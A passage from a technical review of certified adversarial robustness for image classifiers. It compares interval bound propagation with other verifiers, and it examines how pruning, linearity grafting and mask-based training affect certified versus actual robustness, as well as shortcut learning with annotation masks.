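If two pixels have values 0.6 and 0.4 and ε is 0.1, the interval for a neuron that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.1 has centre 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.1 = 0.1 and radius 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The neuron's value therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.6, or between 0 and 0.6 after the ReLU. These limits are exact. In later layers the intervals are usually too wide, because IBP assumes that all the neurons could reach their extremes at once, even though they depend on the same pixels.

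After the last layer, each label's score has an interval. The picture is certified if the lower end of the true label's interval is above the upper end of every other label's interval.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained networks to minimise

L = κℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ)ℓ(ẑ, y).

Here z contains the scores for the clean picture and ℓ is the usual loss for the true label y. The worst-case scores, ẑ, combine the lowest possible score for the true label with the highest possible score for every other label. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, so the network first learns to classify clean pictures. Gowal and colleagues then gradually lower κ, typically to ½, and raise ε. The final training ε doesn't have to match the test ε. Their best network for handwritten digits at a test ε of 0.1 was trained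 with ε = 0.2.

Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) tightens the bounds as well as changing the network's answers. In a small experiment with 13 points in a plane, Gowal and colleagues compared IBP's bounds with the outputs the network could actually produce. The bounds were very loose at first and tightened during training.

### The on/off mask inside a network

A ReLU layer in effect multiplies its inputs by a mask that has a 1 for each neuron with a positive input and a 0 for every other neuron. The mask depends on the image, so an attacker who alters the image can change the mask. A verifier has to account for every mask the attacker could cause.

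Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, call a ReLU stable on a picture if it stays on, or stays off, under every allowed change. If all the ReLUs are stable, only one mask is possible and the network behaves like a linear function on all the pictures the attacker can produce. Each unstable ReLU can double the number of masks an exact verifier has to consider, so 100 unstable ReLUs could lead to 2¹⁰⁰ masks in the worst case.

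Faster verifiers avoid this by using bounds that hold whether the ReLU is on or off. Let z be the input of an unstable ReLU, with lower limit l and upper limit u. IBP records only that the output lies between 0 and u. DeepZ, another verifier, keeps track of how the output depends on z:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l), with λ = u/(u − l).

If z lies between −1 and 1, λ is ½ and the output lies between z/2 and z/2 + ½. Over the whole range of z, DeepZ therefore allows outputs from −0.5 to 1. This is looser than IBP's range of 0 to 1 and includes negative values, which a ReLU can't produce.

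But DeepZ gives tighter bounds when neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(z), and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. IBP gives a range of −1 to 1, since it allows one neuron to output 0 while the other outputs 1. The z/2 terms cancel in DeepZ's calculation, which leaves a range of −0.5 to 0.5.

We can build two tiny networks from these pieces, each of which only one of the verifiers can certify. The table shows the true label's margin over the only other label, with z again between −1 and 1.

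| Lead of the true label | Actual minimum | IBP's lower limit | DeepZ's lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z) + 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| ReLU(z) − ReLU(z) + 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Both networks are robust, because the lead is always positive. IBP certifies only the first and DeepZ only the second. Deleting the two neurons that cancel in the second network would raise IBP's lower limit from −0.25 to 0.75 without changing any of the network's answers. Training could make similar changes, so IBP-certified accuracy could rise without the network resisting any more attacks. This can't happen with PatchCleanser's check, which depends only on the network's labels for masked pictures.

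### Certifying with a different verifier

Jovanović and colleagues tested how much this matters in trained networks. They trained a five-layer dense network and a small convolutional one on MNIST's handwritten digits with each of several verifiers, then certified every network with all of them. The table below shows the results for IBP and DeepZ, and its last column gives accuracy under an attack that searched for a harmful change in 100 steps. In the paper's cross-verifier table, the headings for DeepZ and another verifier, CROWN, appear to be swapped, since the figures match the paper's main results only if the headings are switched. The figures below follow the main results.

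| Network and ε | Trained with | Certified by IBP | Certified by DeepZ | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 0.1 | IBP | 89.5% | 44.7% | 90.7% |
| Dense, 0.1 | DeepZ | 0.0% | 92.5% | 95.1% |
| Dense, 0.3 | IBP | 74.0% | 3.7% | 80.8% |
| Dense, 0.3 | DeepZ | 0.0% | 64.2% | 77.9% |
| Convolutional, 0.1 | IBP | 94.6% | 92.3% | 95.0% |
| Convolutional, 0.1 | DeepZ | 12.0% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
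| Convolutional, 0.3 | IBP | 86.8% | 12.4% | 89.7% |
| Convolutional, 0.3 | DeepZ | 0.4% | 69.8% | 87.0% |

Three of the four IBP-trained networks did much worse under DeepZ, and the two at ε = 0.3 lost nearly all their certificates. The convolutional network at ε = 0.1 was a clear exception. IBP certified almost nothing on three of the DeepZ-trained networks and only 12.0% on the fourth.

DeepZ is normally a stronger verifier than IBP. Jovanović and colleagues found that it certified far more pictures than IBP on networks with ordinary training, but fewer on networks trained with IBP. Xiao and colleagues mention a similar result from 2018, in which each of two different verifiers worked much less well on networks trained for the other.

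Some verifiers certify every picture that IBP does, whatever the network. One is hBox, whose bounds are at least as tight as IBP's for every neuron. On the four IBP-trained networks, its results were within 0.1 points of IBP's. On the DeepZ-trained convolutional network at ε = 0.1, hBox certified 92.6% of pictures and IBP certified 12.0%. hBox handles stable ReLUs exactly and treats only unstable ones as separate intervals. Most of the important ReLUs in that network were therefore probably stable, and IBP failed because it didn't track how the neurons depended on each other.

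Training with a verifier as loose as IBP often works better than training with a tighter one. At ε = 0.3, the convolutional network trained and certified with IBP reached 86.8%, while the one trained and certified with DeepZ reached 69.8%. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to the training loss. DeepZ's λ is a ratio that depends on the weights, and the ratios build up from layer to layer into a complicated function on which training can get stuck. IBP's bounds change much more simply with the weights. They are also faster to compute. Gowal and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per pass through the digits for a small network, compared with two minutes for a method based on the same bounds as DeepZ.

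### What a failed proof means

A verifier can fail to certify a picture even when no attack on it exists. The table shows that DeepZ's failures are weak evidence that these networks are vulnerable. For the dense network trained with IBP at ε = 0.3, IBP certified 74.0% of the digits and DeepZ certified 3.7%. So on at least 70.3% of the digits, DeepZ failed even though IBP had proved that no allowed change could alter the correct label. The same argument applies in reverse to the networks trained with DeepZ.

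An exact solver measures the networks' robustness more accurately than IBP does. Gowal and colleagues ran a solver on IBP-trained networks, giving it ten minutes per image, and compared its results with IBP's.

| Pictures and ε | Certified by IBP | Proved by the solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.0% | 85.1% |
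| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.1% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.6% | 32.0% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 60.7% | 62.4% |

IBP understated provable robustness by less than one percentage point in five of the seven rows, and by 5.9 points in the worst. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the network labelled 97.9% of digits correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between 97.8% and 97.9%.

The IBP-trained network is also much more robust than an ordinary one. At ε = 0.2, an attack made a normally trained network mislabel 99.6% of the digits, while the solver proved the IBP-trained network correct on 95.5%. By contrast, the vision transformer that Zhou and colleagues tuned on masked images almost always failed under 32-pixel patches without its defence.

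"Overfitting to the verifier" is therefore a misleading term if it suggests that the robustness is false. The IBP-trained networks do resist the attacks in the threat model, but their robustness is easy to prove with IBP and can be very hard to prove with DeepZ. This dependence on a proof method matters when someone compares training methods using a single verifier, because the comparison will favour networks trained for that verifier. Gowal and colleagues used the exact solver for this reason. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) also warns that a mismatch between the training method and the verifier can bias certification results.

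Attacks alone would not be enough to answer this question, because they can miss a weakness. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, a small network still labelled a handwritten 8 correctly after an attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts, but an exhaustive search found an allowed change that made the network label it 2. Jovanović and colleagues also trained a network on attacked digits instead of bounds. At ε = 0.3, it labelled 91.0% correctly under attack, but the best of their five verifiers could certify only 11.9%. Without an exact solver, its robust accuracy could be anywhere between those two figures.

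Researchers now often use different methods for training and for the final certificate. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says that IBP is at the core of all recent leading methods for certified training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains that after training, tighter bounds are preferable, in verifiers that split the problem into cases. For instance, in the two tiny networks above, such a verifier could consider z below 0 and z above 0 separately. DeepZ's bounds are exact in both cases, so the verifier would certify both networks if it used them.

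Newer training methods also depend less on IBP's full bound. According to *CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark for certified training, SABR applies IBP to a small, carefully chosen part of the allowed changes. MTL-IBP combines the loss from an attack with the loss from IBP's bounds. The resulting networks may be less closely fitted to IBP, although nobody seems to have repeated the cross-verifier experiment on them.

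All these certificates assume exact arithmetic. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that rounding errors in real software can lead a verifier to certify a false claim.

### What the proofs rely on

Even if a certificate is valid, the network may be robust for reasons that would surprise a person. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the parts of a picture on which a proof depends. They examined the layer just before the label scores and called the interval that the verifier computes for each neuron there a proof feature. Each one gets a priority,

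|cᵀw| · max(|l|, |u|),

where l and u are the ends of the interval, w contains the neuron's weights towards the label scores, and c compares the true label with a rival. The priority is therefore an upper limit on how much the neuron can contribute to the proof.

Their algorithm keeps the half of the features with the highest priorities, sets the outgoing weights of the rest to zero, and runs the verifier again. If the proof still works, it discards the other half permanently. If the proof fails, it keeps the high-priority half and searches the other half for more features that the proof needs. To see which pixels matter, they then measured how the midpoint of each remaining interval shifts with the size of the change allowed at each pixel.

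The verifier certified 473 of 500 digits at ε = 0.1 for a network trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines IBP with the tighter bounds of CROWN. A few of the network's 100 features were usually enough to keep the proof, with an average of 6.2.

The maps of important pixels differed with the training method. In ordinary networks, the most important feature depended partly on the background. In networks trained on attacked pictures, it depended less on the background. In the CROWN-IBP networks, it ignored most of the background but also missed meaningful parts of the object. A method that combines attacks with bounds fell between these extremes, with a feature that included little background and more of the object. SABR gave sensible maps on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that training may have constrained the MNIST network too heavily.

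The neurons that matter most in these proofs do not seem to depend strongly on the verifier. DeepZ and a refined version of CROWN gave the same most important feature in at least 97% of proofs for every network tested, although their intervals differed. For the CROWN-IBP network at ε = 0.1, the top ten features were the same in 80% of proofs. However, the comparison included only pictures that both verifiers could certify, so it left out the cases where the choice of verifier mattered most. Banerjee and colleagues also did not include plain IBP among the verifiers or the training methods.

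They judged the maps by eye, mostly on selected examples, and applied their method to only one layer of fairly small networks. The maps suggest that certified training can make a network rely on too little of the object, but they don't show whether this came from IBP's particular bounds or from requiring robustness in general.

### How much near-identical networks differ

Le and Cao tested how much certified robustness depends on chance. They trained ten copies of a small four-layer network on MNIST, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. They stopped training each copy once it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test digits. They then gave α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines linear bounds with case splitting, five minutes to certify each of 100 digits.

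| ε | Average certified | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

Networks with nearly the same natural accuracy (a standard deviation of 0.057 points) had very different certified accuracy. In a task to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

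The 28.9-point spread is so large partly because Le and Cao measured it around ε = 0.007, where the average certified share falls by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001 in ε. A difference of about 0.001 in the size of the changes that networks can tolerate would therefore be enough to produce it. The spread might come from real differences in robustness or from differences in how quickly the verifier could finish. Le and Cao report no attack results that would separate the two explanations.

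Le and Cao also note that the spread is larger than the biggest improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported margins of error, and conclude that those improvements may be unconvincing. But their networks had only ordinary training, whereas many of those papers trained networks specifically for certification. Networks trained with IBP appear to be much more consistent. When Jovanović and colleagues trained each network with ten seeds at ε = 0.3, the standard deviation on MNIST was 2.5 points for the dense network and 0.6 for the convolutional one. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it was 1.8 and 0.9 points. The comparison is rough because these tests used other networks, a different verifier and a much larger ε. Even a spread of 2.5 points can matter, though, because the 74.0% that Jovanović and colleagues report for the dense network is the best of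 ten runs, which averaged 70.7%.

Le and Cao also split their 100 pictures into two halves to test whether a seed that did well on one half would do well on the other. On MNIST, it nearly always did, with correlations of at least 0.97. On the Mars photographs, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. Chance could explain much of that weaker agreement, because each half had only 50 pictures and the seeds' results differed less than on MNIST.

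## Can masks over weights and neurons overfit too?

Training with interval bounds changes a network's weights without removing any. Engineers can also make a network easier to verify by deleting weights or replacing some of its ReLUs, using a binary mask to record which weights and ReLUs they keep. This mask becomes part of the network, so the certificate covers the masked network.

A mask over weights or neurons could overfit in two ways. It might help the verifier find proofs without making the network harder to attack. Or the network's robustness might depend on that exact mask, and disappear if the engineer removed a slightly different set of weights.

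### How a mask makes a proof easier

Let θ be the network's weights and m a list of zeros and ones of the same length. The pruned network uses the weights m⊙θ. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, while structured pruning removes whole neurons or channels with all their connections.

Removing weights narrows the verifier's intervals directly, because every nonzero weight adds to a neuron's radius in IBP. For example, a thousand weights of 0.01, on inputs with a radius of 0.1, add 1 to the neuron's radius.

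Narrower intervals also leave fewer ReLUs unstable. The verifier has to approximate each unstable ReLU, and later layers multiply the resulting errors by their weights and add them up. Fewer unstable ReLUs also help a complete verifier, which splits them into on and off cases until it finds an answer or runs out of time.

*Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces some unstable ReLUs with a linear function az + b, where z is the neuron's input and a and b are learned. A linear function has no on and off cases, so the verifier doesn't have to approximate it. Deleting a neuron is the special case where a and b are both zero.

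A small example separates an easier proof from greater robustness. Suppose an attacker can move z anywhere between −1 and 1, and the true label's lead over its only rival is

c − ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z),

where c is 1.5 for picture A and 1.2 for picture B. Only one of the two neurons can be on at a time, so the lead never falls below c − 1. IBP assumes that both could reach 1 together, so its lower limit is c − 2. Now delete the second neuron. Suppose also that retraining the smaller network costs some accuracy and lowers c by 0.3 for both pictures.

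| Network | A: actual minimum lead | A: IBP's limit | B: actual minimum lead | B: IBP's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Second neuron deleted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Deleted, then retrained | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Deleting the neuron lets IBP certify both pictures, but their actual minimum leads stay the same. After retraining, IBP still certifies A, but an attack now succeeds on B. Compared with the original network, certified accuracy has risen from 0% to 50%, and accuracy under the best attack has fallen from 100% to 50%. A complete verifier could have certified both pictures on the original network, but on a large network it may run out of time before checking every case.

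### Pruning

*Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* measured this trade-off on 200 images using Beta-CROWN, a complete verifier, with a limit of five minutes per image. In each round of the standard method it tested, the researchers trained the network, masked out the fifth of the remaining convolutional weights that were closest to zero, and reset the others to their starting values before training again. After 16 rounds, about 3% of the convolutional weights remained.

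The table shows results before and after this kind of pruning for networks trained on adversarial images. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on FashionMNIST and up to 2/255 on the other two datasets.

| Pictures | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 55.4% | 1.5% → 23.5% | 279 → 135 |
| SVHN | 94.8% → 92.3% | 89.2% → 84.4% | 2.0% → 31.0% | 294 → 188 |
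| FashionMNIST | 85.2% → 80.2% | 81.2% → 75.3% | 1.5% → 39.0% | 298 → 86 |

The researchers tried nine pruning methods on each dataset. In all 27 cases, certified accuracy rose and accuracy under attack fell. Certified accuracy probably rose because pruning made many proofs short enough to finish within the verifier's five-minute limit. Before pruning, the average times were close to that limit, so the verifier must have run out of time on most pictures.

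Part of the fall in accuracy under attack comes from lower natural accuracy, since a picture that the network mislabels without an attack can't count as robust. On CIFAR-10, the pruned network kept the right label under attack for 89% of the pictures it had labelled correctly, compared with 83% before pruning. On SVHN and FashionMNIST, that share fell by one to three percentage points. The certified figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers verified every pruned version of a network and reported the one with the highest certified accuracy.

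Pruning looks better for networks trained with CROWN-IBP. On CIFAR-10, averaged over five random seeds, natural accuracy rose from 54.1% to 61.0% and certified accuracy from 43.0% to 50.1%. The study gives no attack results for these networks, but verification took less than seven seconds per picture on average, so only about 2% of pictures can have used the full five minutes. Unless the verifier often gave up early for some other reason, it proved or disproved robustness for nearly every picture, so most of the seven-point gain is probably real robustness.

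The certificates of these pruned networks didn't depend on a single verifier either. IBP alone certified 47.2% and CROWN 43.6%, although the study doesn't include the unpruned network's results with those two verifiers.

More pruning eventually destroys what the network has learned. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that pruning alone can only improve certified robustness in networks that control simulated walking figures. In one of its tests, however, measured robustness rose at first and then collapsed after pruning removed more than half of the weights. According to the paper, pruning lowers a network's overall sensitivity but does not remove its weaknesses to specific input patterns.

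### Replacing ReLUs with linear functions

Chen and colleagues started with a network trained on adversarial images. They looked for ReLUs that were unstable on many images but had little influence on the network's output, replaced them with linear functions, and trained the network further.

Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, changed how the neurons are selected. They look for neurons that contribute most to the width of the intervals in the next layer. A neuron's score is the largest value of

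|w| · (u − l)

over a sample of training pictures and the neuron's connections to selected neurons in the next layer. Here w is the weight of the connection, and l and u are the neuron's lower and upper limits. The algorithm works backwards from the last layers and combines this score with a count of how often each neuron is unstable. The mask is thus chosen after the first round of training and stays fixed while the weights, slopes and intercepts are tuned on attacked pictures.

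The table shows CIFAR-10 results with changes of up to 2/255. Han and Kim attacked each picture with 100 steps from each of 100 starting points, and used α,β-CROWN to certify the first 1,000 test pictures.

| Network | Unstable ReLUs | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B (small) | 16.7% → 5.1% | 80.1% → 73.2% | 63.0% → 57.2% | 36.7% → 51.6% |
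| ConvBig (seven layers) | 17.8% → 5.6% | 86.8% → 74.3% | 74.0% → 58.3% | 1.5% → 46.2% |
| ConvHuge (17 million weights) | 17.3% → 8.8% | 89.6% → 79.6% | 74.1% → 62.6% | 0.2% → 32.3% |

Accuracy under attack fell in all three networks. On ConvBig, the new selection rule raised certified accuracy by 10.9 points over the older rule's 35.3%, but lowered accuracy under attack by 3.2 points from 61.5%. Han and Kim think the older rule preserves more accuracy because it replaces neurons that matter less.

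They also pruned some weights and added a loss that pushes the remaining unstable ReLUs to stay on or off. ConvHuge then reached 51.4% certified accuracy and 55.8% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Before grafting, the range was 0.2% to 74.1%. The higher certified accuracy is very useful to someone who needs a proven figure. But the new network is less robust than the original unless the attack on the original missed a harmful change on at least 18% of the pictures.

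Optimising for the verifier's intervals can lower certified accuracy. On MNIST, Han and Kim's method with the extra loss certified 81.8% of digits, compared with 95.3% for the older grafting method with a different stability loss. Accuracy under attack was also lower, at 86.7% compared with 97.7%.

Han and Kim explain their gains through the local Lipschitz constant, which measures how much the network's output can change per unit of change in the input near a given image. They prove that suitable linear replacements lower this constant, but they calculate it from the verifier's bounds. The reduction could therefore come from tighter bounds as well as from a less sensitive network.

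Certified training can make a network much easier to verify without losing much resistance to attacks. In Han and Kim's comparison on CNN-B, MTL-IBP reached 57.0% certified accuracy and 62.0% accuracy under attack, almost as high as the original network's 63.0%. MTL-IBP took 183 minutes to train, while grafting took 39 minutes.

Networks can also learn stable ReLUs without a mask. Xiao and colleagues did this by adding a term to the loss, which made exact verification considerably faster, according to *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026). In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024), Liu, Zhao and colleagues search for a nearby image that changes the pattern of active neurons as much as possible, and train the network to keep the pattern the same. On their largest MNIST network, with changes of up to 0.2, α,β-CROWN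 certified 46.3% of the digits with this training and at most 2.3% with three other training methods. All four networks labelled about 96% of the digits correctly under attack, so the new training made proofs far easier to find but left measured robustness almost unchanged.

That balance depends on the details. When Liu and colleagues combined their method with standard adversarial training on a small MNIST network, certified accuracy at 0.3 rose by 16.8 points and accuracy under attack fell by 15.2.

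### Masks that choose which weights to update

Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse Transfer Learning Accelerates and Enhances Certified Robustness* (2025), use a mask to choose which weights may change when they adapt a network trained on one task to another. The other weights are frozen, not deleted. During this second round of training, the algorithm regularly updates the mask by freezing weights with small values and freeing others with large gradients, which indicate that changing them would help.

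Randomized smoothing certifies the result, using about 1,000 noisy copies of each picture. If the verifier has already run the original network on those copies, it only has to calculate the effect of the updated weights. On CIFAR-10, updating 8% of the weights in whole channels cut verification time by 72.8%. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 was 57.6%, compared with 61.2% when every weight could change. The changing mask and a new stability loss together raised the 57.6% to 60.6%.

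The stability loss keeps each neuron's interval close to its interval in the original network. Li and colleagues always tested it together with the changing mask, so it is unclear how much each contributes. But when every weight could change, leaving no mask to choose, certified accuracy still rose by one point, so the loss seems to help on its own.

They don't report accuracy under attack. But randomized smoothing only counts the labels of noisy copies, so a mask can't raise certified accuracy by tightening intervals. Any increase means the network labels noisy copies more consistently, which makes the smoothed classifier more robust. The benefit to the verifier appears separately, as time saved.

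### C-SAM

*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026) addresses the other kind of overfitting, in which a network depends on one exact mask. Its method, C-SAM, builds on sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that small changes to its weights hardly affect the loss. Pruning changes a network more abruptly, so C-SAM varies the pruning mask rather than the weights.

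Training has three stages:

1. Train the full network for 50 epochs on ordinary pictures and altered copies, such as faces with an added smile.
2. Freeze the weights and spend 100 epochs learning a soft mask C, which gives each weight or channel a value between 0 and 1.
3. Keep the highest values in each layer, delete the rest, and tune the remaining weights for another 50 epochs.

In the second stage, the algorithm adds random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to every entry of C, then cuts off values below 0 or above 1. It draws several noisy masks this way and minimises

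L = 5L_stab + L_ratio + L_consis + 0.0001‖C‖₁.

- L_stab is the squared difference between the network's output probabilities for the same picture under two noisy masks.
- L_ratio penalises large differences between the outputs for a picture and its altered copy.
- L_consis penalises differences between the outputs with a noisy soft mask and with the final kind of mask, which contains only zeros and ones.
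- ‖C‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries, so this term encourages smaller values.

L_ratio is based on the condition used for certification. Let d be half the gap between the two highest probabilities for the original picture, and Z the largest change in any label's probability after the picture is altered. If Z is smaller than d, the predicted label can't change. For example, if the two highest probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, d is 0.25. If every probability changes by less than 0.25, the leading label stays above 0.45 and every other label stays below 0.45. L_ratio therefore penalises high values of Z/d. It uses different noisy masks for the original and altered pictures, which He and Chen say is "to prevent overfitting to a specific subnetwork".

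The certificate is weaker than the others in this section because it covers random changes, not the worst one. The changes are a smile on a celebrity's face, warm sunlight on a flower, or fog on a CIFAR-10 picture, each at a random strength. A picture counts as certified if the estimated chance of a wrong label is at most one in 1,000. The estimate uses ten batches of 100 changed copies, and by He and Chen's formula it has roughly a one-in-1,000 chance of being too low. An attacker who could choose the strength might still find one that gives the wrong label.

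The reported gain of up to 42% is in percentage points and comes from the GoogLeNet network on the faces. The table compares networks with half their weights removed, with certified accuracy measured on 100 test pictures. "Simple pruning" means removing the weights closest to zero.

| Network | Certified: unpruned | Certified: simple pruning | Certified: C-SAM | Natural: simple pruning | Natural: C-SAM |
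|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 22% | 7% | 49% | 44.1% | 70.9% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 33% | 6% | 44% | 33.9% | 68.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 66% | 54% | 74% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

The 42-point gain is measured against a network that had lost much of its natural accuracy, which limited how many certificates it could receive. For ResNet-18, where natural accuracy was similar, the gain was 20 points. That gain shrank to eight points when He and Chen added 4,000 altered pictures to the training data instead of 1,000, because simple pruning then reached 66%. C-SAM also beat the unpruned network on faces, but not on foggy CIFAR-10 pictures, where it certified 82% with the larger training set, compared with 86% for the unpruned network.

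He and Chen removed the parts of the objective one at a time for ResNet-18 on faces. Without L_stab, certified accuracy fell from 74% to 68%. That drop is only six pictures, so the benefit of training the network to give consistent outputs under different masks could be partly luck. Removing L_ratio lowered accuracy by eight points, and removing L_consis lowered it by seven.

They report neither C-SAM's accuracy under attack nor how often the sampled alterations changed a label. The second figure would show whether C-SAM made the labels steadier or only made the condition easier to meet. A picture can fail the condition even though its label is safe. For example, if the probabilities move from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2, the right label becomes more likely, but Z is 0.2 and d is only 0.1. Since C-SAM chooses its mask by minimising Z/d, it could gain certificates on such pictures without preventing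 any mistakes.

It is also unclear whether the finished network tolerates other masks. C-SAM varies the mask only while the weights are frozen. The final 50 epochs use one fixed mask and the ordinary loss, so the weights could still adapt to that mask. He and Chen could test this by changing a few entries of the final mask and remeasuring certified accuracy without retraining.

Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, keep several masks in use while the weights are learning. Their method, CACTUS, trains the full network together with pruned versions of it, for example one with 70% of the weights removed. It minimises the average of

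λL_std + (1 − λ)L_cert

over all these versions, where L_std is the usual loss on clean pictures, L_cert is SABR's certified loss, and λ sets the balance. CACTUS recalculates the masks for every batch of pictures, because the smallest weights change as training continues. Xu and Singh report that the resulting networks keep high certified accuracy at several levels of pruning without retraining. This is closer to a test of dependence on one mask than anything reported for C-SAM, but the masks still follow a rule that the network met in training. Removing weights at random would be a harder test.

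## Does certified indifference to a marked region make a network use the right features?

A network can learn a shortcut, a cue that goes with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. To correct this, engineers can penalise the network during training for responding to parts of the pictures that a person has marked as irrelevant. An interval-bound proof that the network ignores the marked region doesn't show what it uses instead. Even a network that gives the right label may rely on a second shortcut that nobody marked.

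### A digit with a grey square in the corner

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) created a test called Decoy MNIST by adding a 4 by 4 pixel grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit. In the training pictures, the square's shade was 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 0 had a square of shade 255 and a 9 had one of shade 30. In the test pictures, the shade was random. A small network labelled 99.6% of the training pictures correctly but only 55% of the test pictures. On digits without the squares, it reached 96% in testing.

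Their remedy uses an annotation mask m, which is 1 at every pixel the person marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. In a slightly simplified form, training minimises

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖m⊙∇ₓf(x)‖² + β‖θ‖².

The gradient ∇ₓf(x) measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel, so the second term penalises responses to the marked pixels. The third term is weight decay, which keeps the weights θ small. With the penalty, the decoy no longer misled the network.

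Ross and colleagues shrank the gradients in the marked region rather than enlarging them elsewhere because they didn't know in advance how large the useful gradients should be. So only the ordinary loss ℓ trains the network to use the digit.

### Why a small gradient is not enough

A gradient describes only very small changes. The squares in Decoy MNIST have ten shades in training, spaced 25 apart. A network could predict the label entirely from the square and still have zero gradient there on every training picture, if its response to the shade were a staircase, flat around each of the ten shades and steep halfway between them.

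*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* deals with this by making larger changes to the marked pixels. Its interval version lets only the marked pixels vary, from x − εm to x + εm, and adds IBP's worst-case loss to the ordinary loss. An interval of 13 shades in each direction would reach past the steps of the staircase. A guarantee for every possible shade would need an interval from 0 to 255.

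The paper compares this with the gradient penalty, with random noise in the marked region, and with an attack that searches the region for the most harmful change. It uses a harder Decoy MNIST in which the decoy fills half the picture, photographs of healthy and diseased leaves with the background marked, and skin lesions from the ISIC collection. About half of the benign lesions in ISIC have a colourful patch beside them, while the cancers have none.

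The table shows worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any group of test pictures. For digits and leaves, each label is a group. The skin pictures form three groups: cancers, benign lesions with a patch, and benign lesions without one.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
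| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Attack | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| IBP | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Attack and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

On Decoy MNIST, the combinations did far better than either part alone, and the gradients may explain why. With the gradient penalty, the typical gradient in the decoy half was tiny, 0.0023, but still 26% as large as in the digit half, so the penalty had apparently dampened the response to the digit too. With IBP, the decoy gradient was much larger, 6.7, but only 5% as large as the digit gradient, so IBP kept a strong response to the digit but did not fully remove the response to the decoy.

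A calculation in the paper shows why a network can keep some dependence on the marked pixels even when training changes them. Suppose D irrelevant pixels each reveal the answer exactly, and one relevant pixel reveals it with an error of variance 1/K. If training adds random noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant pixel, a linear model gives the relevant pixel a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 100, the weight is 91% for ten irrelevant pixels but only 9% for a thousand, because the noise averages out over many pixels.

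On the skin lesions, the gains in the worst group came largely with worse results on the cancers. The shortcut is absent from the cancers and from the benign lesions without a patch, so the network has to judge the lesion itself in those pictures.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Cancer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
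| IBP | 68.4% | 67.7% | 68.1% |
| Attack and gradient penalty | 69.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

The average barely changed, and the standard deviations between runs ranged from about two to eleven points. The networks misclassified fewer benign lesions as cancer but missed more cancers. There is little evidence that they got better at distinguishing the two.

The networks hadn't become indifferent to the patch either. Painting over the patches with an average colour cut accuracy on those benign lesions from 98.5% to 81.6% after IBP training and from 99.0% to 62.2% after training with attacks, although both lower figures varied by about 17 points between runs. Training with IBP bounds doesn't guarantee a certificate for every test picture, and the paper reports accuracy but not the number of certificates.

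### Measuring fragility inside and outside the mark

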